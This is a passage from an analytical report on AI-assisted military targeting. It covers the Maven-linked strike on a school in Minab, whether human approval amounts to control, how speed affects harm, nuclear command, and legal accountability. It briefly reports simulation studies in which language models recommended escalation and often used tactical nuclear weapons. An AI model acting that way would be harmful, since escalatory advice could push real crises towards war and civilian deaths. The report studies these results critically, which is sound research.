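Here *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong ones that officers reject, and *f* is the share of right ones they reject. One observed percentage isn't enough to determine all three. A high rejection rate is also ambiguous, because it could result from bad software, alert officers or unjustified distrust.

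The log is still useful for spotting changes. If a unit's rejection rate falls from 10% to 1% in the week its workload triples, a commander should ask why. Setting a target rate would be a mistake, because officers could meet a 5% quota by rejecting recommendations arbitrarily.

To learn *c* and *f*, an army has to know which recommendations were wrong. Investigations after strikes can reveal some of the bad approvals. Refusals are harder to judge, because if an officer declines to strike the vehicle and it drives away, nobody may ever learn what it was. Following some of the refused targets with a drone would help.

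### What would settle the question

The most direct way to test whether approval amounts to control is to plant errors in the system's recommendations. In exercises, serving officers would use the real system for full shifts at the pace they expect in war, and only the testers would know which recommendations were wrong. The errors should include false labels, outdated maps, evacuations missing from the data, and real threats that the software fails to flag, which the West Point experiment could not test. Testers would randomly assign some officers to judge each case before seeing the recommendation and others to see the recommendation first.

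The main results would be the share of wrong recommendations that officers refused and the share of right ones they approved. To be 95% confident that officers catch at least 95% of a particular kind of error, testers would need to plant 59 examples and see the officers catch every one. Testers should also cancel some attacks after approval and record whether the order to stop reaches the weapon in time.

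No army has published a test of a targeting system in use that plants errors among the recommendations to see whether officers catch them. Approval would count as control if the officers caught nearly all the planted errors, accepted most of the sound recommendations and could stop an attack they had approved. Officers who caught only a few of the errors at wartime pace would not control the strikes, even if every strike required their approval.

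## Whether faster decisions reduce or increase harm

An officer with half an hour to examine a target will usually catch more errors than one with a minute. But waiting can also cost lives, because a rocket launcher that escapes can fire again. Supporters of faster targeting argue that it catches targets before they move and may save lives by ending wars sooner. Critics reply that it leaves less time to check targets and for governments to talk to each other.

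### Where the saved minutes go

Suppose the vehicle beside the warehouse will drive off in 20 minutes. Staff need 15 minutes to gather the data and write the fire order, and a rocket needs 4 minutes to launch and arrive. That leaves one minute to check whether the vehicle really is a launcher. If software cuts the staff work to 3 minutes, 13 minutes remain, which may be enough for a second camera angle. In general,

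time for checks = time until the target leaves − staff work − time for the weapon to arrive.

Faster software can make a strike safer only if the commander uses the saved time for checks. The commander could instead use it to strike earlier or attack more targets.

A staff that orders 100 strikes and gets 2% of them wrong hits two wrong places. If better tools halve the error rate but the staff now orders 1,000 strikes, it hits ten. Albergotti warns that automation increases the potential number of strikes and could "make deadly errors at scale". But if the army would have attacked the same 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly, it would have hit 20 wrong places at the old error rate, so the faster method would spare ten.

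Speed is most obviously useful against moving targets. A building will usually still be there tomorrow, so the main military reason to hit it quickly is surprise. Surprise was part of the American plan for Iran, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Officials told Bloomberg that planners looked for targets whose loss could paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond.

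### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command said its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

Officials have openly said they used AI, but not exactly what it did. Admiral Cooper said in March that a variety of AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority. Officials told Bloomberg that it cut some work from hours to minutes.

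A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty reviewers, the size of the targeting cell in the Army's best-known claim for Maven, would have 50 targets each. They would have about 29 minutes per target if they all worked 24 hours without a break, or about 14 minutes if they split into two 12-hour shifts. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) says the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes in one hour, which would give each of the 20 reviewers 72 seconds per target.

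These figures would be misleading if staff had prepared many of the targets in advance, because they measure how fast the force attacked, not how long anyone studied each target. If the same 20 people had worked on the list of 1,000 targets for 60 days, ten hours a day, they would have had 12 hours of staff time for each one. Striking that many well-studied targets in a day takes a lot of coordination, and doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless.

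Preparing targets early helps only if the facts about them stay the same. A commander relying on a December review won't know that a family moved into the building in January, so somebody has to check again shortly before the attack. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault, which came in the last days of February, left less time to finalise targets. Central Command has not published how many of the 1,000 targets its staff had prepared earlier, or how recently anyone had checked them.

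### The strike on the school in Minab

At least one of those first-day targets was a school. Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab at about 10:45 a.m. NDTV reports that they were two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

Counts of the dead vary. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175. Reports of Iranian state media's figure conflict. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 people, while Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Later counts are lower and closer together. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), in an assessment updated in October that includes a pharmacy next door, counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Bloomberg reported more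 than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The best-supported estimate is about 156 dead, mostly children.

The school stood on land once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and separate school entrance by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system not connected to the main database that staff used to choose targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the main record.

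A preliminary American inquiry found that Central Command had created the strike coordinates using obsolete Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school as part of the base, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls' school*. The New York Times later reported that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since a photograph taken a year later should have shown the same playground. The officials may have had an older or poorer image, or someone may have misread a good one.

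CNN's sources also said that the targeting system carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the September findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. It also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a missile aimed at the neighbouring base that missed. It judged the American conduct reckless, not merely negligent. The State Department said it gave the findings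 no credibility.

The report of a commander at the site does not appear in the leaked American accounts, but it is compatible with them. Such a tip would seem more believable about a site long listed as an IRGC facility, and because it concerned a person, it would have given staff a reason to hurry.

The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, although officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been practically complete for months. The account of the inquiry's findings therefore depends heavily on unnamed officials.

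### Old data, ignored warnings and Maven

It is easy to blame "AI" for a strike that used Maven, but several different things can go wrong when people use such software.

| Possible fault | What it would mean at Minab | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | The database still listed the school as part of a base | Strong: the preliminary inquiry and several news investigations agree |
| Unconnected records | The 2019 note never reached the targeting database | Good: officials familiar with the inquiry describe it |
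| Disregarded warnings | Commanders approved records marked as out of date | Moderate: CNN's unnamed sources |
| Over-reliance on software | Staff expected Maven to notice old or conflicting intelligence | Moderate: officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Faulty software | Maven garbled sound data or broke down | None |
| A machine's decision | Maven ordered the attack itself | None |

Bloomberg's account gives the software a larger part than Albergotti's sources did in March, without overturning their view that people were to blame. Staff loaded the wrongly classified site into Maven with other possible targets, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command personnel assumed that Maven would catch stale or contradictory intelligence, but Bloomberg could not establish why.

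Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That is a fair answer to a charge of malfunction, since a program that correctly ranks targets using a false record is working as designed. But Palantir has reportedly since changed Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. The change suggests that a useful safeguard was missing, though it might not have worked at Minab. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

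There is therefore good evidence that AI played a role in the process, but not that it malfunctioned. Nor has anyone shown that the strike would have been avoided without Maven. Staff using paper files could have copied the same false entry onto their target list, as happened in Belgrade in 1999. Maven may have made the error more likely by leading staff to trust that the system had checked the record, or by moving so many targets forward that nobody examined this one closely. Investigators could test both explanations against the logs, which are not public.

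Extra time alone would not have saved the school either. The military had about ten years to correct the record and did not. Someone needed to look at a recent picture of the building, which might have taken a few minutes.

Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of the posts. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require such a review. At ten minutes a target, a team of ten could have looked at all 1,000 first-day targets in less than two ten-hour days, while one person would have needed almost 17 days.

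Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from haste in combat, especially when a country chooses when to begin. Her distinction fits Minab well. Even if the planners needed surprise, they could have delayed the whole operation by two days or left unchecked buildings off the first day's list. The tip about a commander would complicate this if it was real, but it concerned one person at a site next to a base, so the planners should have looked more closely at who else was there.

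### Whether speed shortened the war

Supporters could still argue that a fast campaign saves more people than its errors kill. If a war would kill 1,000 civilians a month, ending it two months early would spare 2,000, so a faster campaign that killed 500 more people by mistake would still reduce the total. This argument depends on speed ending the war early, which is hard to know beforehand.

Speed did not bring a quick end to the war in Iran. American and Israeli forces killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first 24 hours, but his son replaced him. In July, according to sources cited by Axios, Admiral Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders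 had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The opening attack also failed to prevent retaliation. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report calling Iran's response "the most intense sustained aerial attack targeting US Forces since World War II". Allied defences intercepted most of it, but a drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. A slower start might have left Iran with more missiles and led to more deaths on both sides, but we can't test this because the war was fought only once.

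Even so, the campaign is weak evidence that rapid targeting produces short wars. Destroying a radar faster helps an air force, but it can't make a government accept terms. The argument is more plausible for a limited aim, such as stopping a battery that is shelling a town, because destroying the battery ends the harm it causes.

### How a crisis could outrun diplomacy

Speed creates another danger when both sides have it. In a hypothetical crisis, each army can detect an attack and respond within ten minutes, but the two governments need two hours to assemble their leaders and reach each other by telephone. The armies could exchange 12 attacks before the leaders first speak. Each side might also fear losing its missiles if it waits, which would give it a reason to let officers or software fire without first getting approval.

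Critics such as Hehir expect autonomous systems to cause unintended escalation in this way. Operation Epic Fury is not an example, because two governments decided to start that war. With few real cases to study, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues, 2025) tested which courses of action seven models recommended in 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. A headquarters that changed its supplier might therefore get more aggressive advice even if nobody had decided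 to adopt a more aggressive policy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as rival leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

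Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end at a set point. This suggests that giving such a model a deadline could be dangerous. It is weaker evidence of how people act when short of time, because the deadline limited the number of moves and did not make the model think faster.

Unlike decisions in a real command post, the models' choices took effect without a cabinet, staff or ally to object, and no lives were at stake. The designer chose the available actions and when the game ended, and a model may respond to a simulated nuclear crisis as if it were dramatic fiction. Payne himself thinks such simulations need to be calibrated against how people reason. Developers have also released newer models since both studies.

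The objection is a strong reason not to treat the 95% as a forecast. It does less to weaken the finding that models differ, because an army might well ask a language model for options in a crisis. The missing experiment would give experienced officials the model's advice and measure whether they escalate more than officials without it.

### Nuclear decisions and resolution 80/23

Several nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision. Russia joined neither statement. India made its own promise in February 2026. These are political commitments, and no inspections confirm them.

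The three Western powers' wording covers both the launch decision and the information that reaches the leader. This matters most when time is short. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If officers need 8 minutes to confirm an attack and the forces need 5 to carry out an order, the leader has 17 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the attack in 3 minutes would give the leader 22. The extra time would help if the warning was correct. If it was false, the leader would spend longer considering a mistake that officers had less time to discover.

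General Assembly resolution 80/23 is the December 2025 text on nuclear command on which India abstained. Ballawar says that it identifies automation bias, technical malfunctions, cyber weaknesses and shorter decision times as risks. It urges states to:

- keep human oversight central to nuclear decisions, even where they adopt AI tools
- develop and publish national policies that commit them to this
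- be more open with each other and build a shared understanding of the risks.

The resolution recognises that AI could help with verification and monitoring, and it calls for interim steps to reduce nuclear risks while disarmament remains incomplete. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. The United States, Britain and France voted against this one despite their 2022 pledge, though their votes do not show that they want a machine to decide.

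One way to protect human judgement is to remove the need for haste. A country that keeps its weapons off high alert, and is confident that enough of them would survive an attack, can wait to see whether a missile warning is real, so its leaders have less need for software that saves a few minutes. India has long supported taking weapons off alert, according to Ballawar.

### What would settle the question

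The most useful evidence on Minab would be the full Pentagon report, with times attached. It should show when staff last looked at the building, how old their picture was, who saw the warnings, and what Maven displayed when the commander approved the target. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes a House defence bill that would require the Pentagon to give a committee the report within 30 days of completing it. The 30 days would not start while the Pentagon calls the inquiry unfinished.

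One strike can't answer the general question, but data from the first month of the war might help. Investigators could take comparable targets, such as fixed buildings near homes, and compare the error rate for those that staff had rechecked within the previous week with the rate for those they had not. If the true rates of choosing the wrong target were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 strikes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The campaign exceeded 13,000 targets in a month, so the sample may be large enough.

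Armed forces may not have the records needed to tell whether faster decisions reduce harm. According to Hehir, the Pentagon, asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. To find out whether its tools reduce harm, an army would have to log their use for every target, record how many minutes of human review each target received, and investigate what each strike hit. Lewis regards this checking afterwards as more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

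Exercises could isolate the effect of speed better than a war can. Organisers could give every team the same software and the same mix of real targets, schools and outdated records, then randomly assign some teams to spend the time it saves on fresh checks and others to strike as many targets as possible. To study escalation, experienced officials could play the same crisis with short and long deadlines, with and without a model's advice, and with a working telephone line to the other side. The organisers would count how often the players used the telephone before they used force.

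## Whether existing law can assign responsibility

Governments broadly agree that people must answer for what these systems do. According to NDTV, India's Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in June 2026 that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". The Geneva experts' September elements also keep accountability with people. It is harder to determine which people are responsible and what evidence a court would need.

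### One wrongful strike and six possible defendants

Suppose the vehicle beside the warehouse was a lorry delivering flour. An analyst had attached a two-year-old report listing the warehouse as an ammunition depot, although it had since become a food store. The software gave the lorry a "launcher" score of 0.93. The commander looked at the screen for a minute and approved the strike, an operator fired, and nine people died. The company that built the model had hardly tested it on vehicles under tarpaulins, and a defence official had approved the model anyway.

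| Who | What someone would have to prove | Where the proof could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Intent to attack civilians, or knowledge that civilian deaths would be clearly excessive | The commander honestly believed the lorry was a launcher |
| Operator | The same, and that the operator knew the order was unlawful or that this was obvious | The operator saw only coordinates |
| Analyst | For a crime, deliberate help in committing it; for military discipline, neglect of a duty to check the report | Nobody committed a crime to help with, and no rule said how old a report could be |
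| Developer | For a crime, deliberate help; for a civil claim, a defective product | The government accepted the design, and courts may bar claims that arise from combat |
| Approving official | For a crime, deliberate help; for discipline, a breach of the approval rules | The rules allowed a waiver, or the file is secret |
| State | That its forces broke a rule, such as the duty to take feasible precautions | The evidence is classified, or no court has jurisdiction |

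The criminal tests in the table broadly follow the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. Under it, an honest mistake about the nature of the target, even a careless one, usually rules out intent. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required less for the crime of attacking civilians, accepting that recklessness, though not negligence, could be enough. A prosecutor using that standard could argue that a commander who saw a warning about the old report and approved the strike anyway took an obvious risk, but would have to prove that the warning was on the screen.

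The American strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, which killed 42 people, did not involve AI, but its aftermath shows how the legal tests for responsibility work. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. They did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

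Senior commanders also have a duty to prevent and punish crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be held criminally responsible for crimes that he or she *should have known* about, but only if a subordinate committed one. The rule therefore doesn't apply if all the subordinates made honest mistakes, or if a drone chose the target by itself, since a drone can't commit a crime.

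The case against the state is simpler. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers disobey orders, so the families would not have to identify the officer at fault and usually would not have to prove intent. They would still have to show a breach, for instance that a recent picture of the warehouse was available and nobody looked at it. If the staff had made every feasible check and still got it wrong, there might be no breach.

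### The argument that a gap exists

Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI for value judgements could create an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility come apart. They are most concerned about systems that set goals and plan their own actions, because the parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody programmed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

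1. To blame a person for a death, we need to show that the person intended it, or at least could have foreseen it.
2. A complex system can cause a death that nobody intended or could have foreseen.
3. Punishing the system makes no sense.
4. So some deaths will have nobody to answer for them, and people who don't expect to answer for mistakes have less reason to avoid them.

The second step is the weakest. Tests can show how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, even if nobody can foresee that it will mistake this particular one. Someone decided to use the software on that road and to allow one minute for each check. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force which deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The organisation campaigns for a treaty,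 but on this point it supports those who say existing law already covers the case.

That reply is convincing as a statement of the law on states, but the remedy it offers is slow and incomplete. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. An American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The case ended without a ruling on whether the attack was lawful.

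Existing law leaves a gap in individual responsibility, because careless killing in war is often not an international crime. Kunduz shows that the gap is older than AI. Software can widen it by dividing knowledge among several people. In the invented strike, the analyst could see the report's date, the developer knew about the tarpaulins, and the commander knew only the score, so none of them knew enough to be clearly guilty.

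Under India's position, an operator could be blamed for an attack without having any record of why the weapon made it. In a May 2025 working paper, India said that "ultimate responsibility" for autonomous weapons rests with "the human operator/user", and that the Geneva experts should not prejudge how the law of state responsibility applies. Two months earlier, it had said that states should be encouraged, but not obliged, to make weapons traceable and explainable. India may mean "user" to include the commander who planned the mission, which would be fairer, but the paper does not define the term.

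### A commander's "moral buffer"

Lieutenant General Shinghal argues that commanders remain fully responsible when a machine advises them. "The AI system cannot provide a moral buffer to the commander," he said in March 2026, according to The New Indian Express. Zampaglione and colleagues use the same term but worry that autonomous weapons do create such a buffer. Both views can be right, since Shinghal is describing commanders' duty and Zampaglione and colleagues are describing what may happen in practice.

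Shinghal also warned that a commander may have to answer for ignoring the software's advice. Courts judge commanders on the information they had at the time, so a score of 0.93 would help a commander who attacked show an honest belief that the lorry was a launcher. The software may therefore provide some legal protection, even if it provides no moral protection. Humanitarian law does not require anyone to attack a lawful target, so a commander who refuses has little to fear from it, and any questions would come from superiors.

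Those questions could still matter more to an officer than a remote chance of prosecution. If a real launcher escapes and kills five soldiers, everyone will know about the deaths, and the high score will be on file. The law on human control that Shinghal wants could also protect officers who refuse a recommendation in good faith, whatever its score.

### Weapons reviews under Article 36

The official who approved the software did so long before the strike. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. During the drafting, some governments proposed an international body to conduct these reviews, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal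 Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Each state therefore reviews its own weapons.

The Protocol has 174 parties, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that the duty to review extends to some software that only makes recommendations. He relies on a common definition of a *means of warfare* as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He argues that Lavender and Gospel meet that definition even though people make the final decision. The Protocol does not define the term, so a government could disagree.

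| Software | Article 36, on Buchan's reading | American policy |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting model in an automated rocket battery | Review needed, as part of a weapon system | Review needed |
| A program that ranks targets for an officer | Review needed, as a means of warfare | Probably no weapons review |
| Terrain maps and navigation | No review | No review |
| A defensive cyber program modified to attack enemy networks | New review, because the change is material | Depends on whether it counts as a weapon |

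Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, offer a second legal basis for reviews, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. They argue that states fall short of their duty under Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law if they field software without checking whether anyone can use it lawfully. In their view, this duty is not limited to weapons or to the period before use. Buchan accepts that Common Article 1 requires reviews but considers the duty narrower than Article 36, because it applies only before a system enters service and covers only humanitarian law, not every rule that binds the state.

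The United States is not a party to the Protocol. It reviews weapons and weapon systems as a matter of policy, but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A 1979 Army regulation counted only those components of a weapon system that directly injure or damage. Maven has no warhead, so that definition would exclude it. The Netherlands and Switzerland would include a targeting sensor that is a critical part of a missile system. Under their approach, it is less clear that Maven would be excluded when it sends fire orders to a battery. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can't tell how the Pentagon's lawyers treated Maven.

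India is not a party either, and it is even harder to establish what it does. Buchan finds that the United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to conduct reviews. The Lieber Institute's *Armenia’s Military Procurement from India and Article 36* (2026), which examines India's sales of rocket launchers and missiles, refers to India's own review, "if any". The voluntary safeguards that India proposed in May 2025 do not include legal reviews, though India may conduct them in secret. Armenia, which is a party, must do its own review whether or not India has done one, because a weapon's lawfulness depends partly on where and how the buyer will use it.

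A good review could have helped establish who was responsible in the case of the flour lorry. Buchan suggests that reviewers attach conditions when they can't be sure how a system will behave, such as allowing it only in stable and predictable surroundings. If the review had allowed the software only with images less than a day old, the commander who ignored that limit would have little excuse. The approving official would have to explain why if the review had set no limit.

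Goussac and Liivoja, however, call reviews essential but insufficient, because suppliers keep updating AI models, reviewers may be unable to see how the models work, and much of the test data belongs to companies. Reviewers also apply the law as it stands, so they can't decide how much human involvement it ought to require.

### The strike in Iraq that nobody could trace

On 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car in Al-Qaim, Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away, his family said. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said image-recognition software had helped find the targets.

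Reporters working on *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars' joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A military spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

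The two answers are compatible, but the first then means very little, because an investigation that can't find out whether staff used AI will find no indication that they did. If Moore's 85 strikes were nearly all of that night's strikes, as seems likely from the numbers, the software probably helped find this target, though this is an inference rather than a documented fact.

The official documents do not fill the gap. CJTF-OIR's *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024), from the American-led task force in Iraq and Syria, accepts that two civilians probably died in that night's strikes and says that the coalition took all reasonable precautions. It does not mention AI or, as Airwars points out, say whether the two died in Iraq or Syria. A condolence letter to al-Rawi's brother in January 2025 makes it fairly clear that the military counted al-Rawi among the dead, although one source had listed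 him as a militia member. His brother says the family received no compensation from the United States.

Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. Without checking whether software contributed to its mistakes, a military can't learn how often it does. Starting these checks may not be hard, because the US agency that analyses satellite imagery already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI. Someone would need to make sure that the notice stays attached when the intelligence enters a strike file.

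The Minab case raises a similar problem with human checks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it was unclear whether staff had vetted the target, a step that was optional.

### What a usable log would hold

For the flour lorry, an investigator would need to reconstruct what the software produced and what each person saw. A usable log would hold:

- the software version, its settings and the threshold in force
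- every image and report behind the recommendation, with its source and date
- the label, score and any warnings that the software produced
- what actually appeared on the commander's screen, which may have left out some of those warnings
- who opened, changed, approved or refused the recommendation, at what time and for what reason
- the estimate of civilian harm and the military advantage the commander expected
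- any later order to stop, and whether it reached the weapon
- what the strike hit, under the same reference number as any later investigation.

Storage should not be an obstacle. If each file took up 10 gigabytes, mostly video, the files for 1,000 strikes in a day would total 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because the files would reveal sensors and sources. An army could seal them and give access to cleared investigators or judges. It should also keep them where the unit under investigation can't edit them.

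The log could not show why a learned model mistook flour for rockets, but a court may not need to know that to decide whether the commander was reckless. It matters more that a warning about the report's age was on the screen for 40 seconds before the commander approved the strike.

### What would settle the question

A court case with a complete log of the software's actions would best test whether existing law can assign responsibility. If the court held a person or the state responsible, existing law would have worked. If it found the strike unlawful but nobody met the legal standard for guilt, there would be a gap in individual criminal responsibility, and lawmakers could decide whether to create an offence of reckless or grossly negligent attack. If a case failed because nobody could show what the software did, the records would need to be fixed first.

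Such a case may be a long way off. The United States, Russia, China and India do not belong to the International Criminal Court, so it can try their soldiers only in limited circumstances, and national courts are often reluctant to judge combat. A public inquiry could come sooner. The Pentagon could publish its Minab findings with the system's logs, removing only what would expose sources, and state what duty each person had and whether they met it.

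Published legal reviews would show whether states are checking this software. Australia has issued a guide to its review process, and France has proposed that governments exchange information about their procedures. The United States could say whether lawyers reviewed Maven and under what conditions they approved it, and India could say whether it conducts legal reviews of software like the programs it used in Operation Sindoor.
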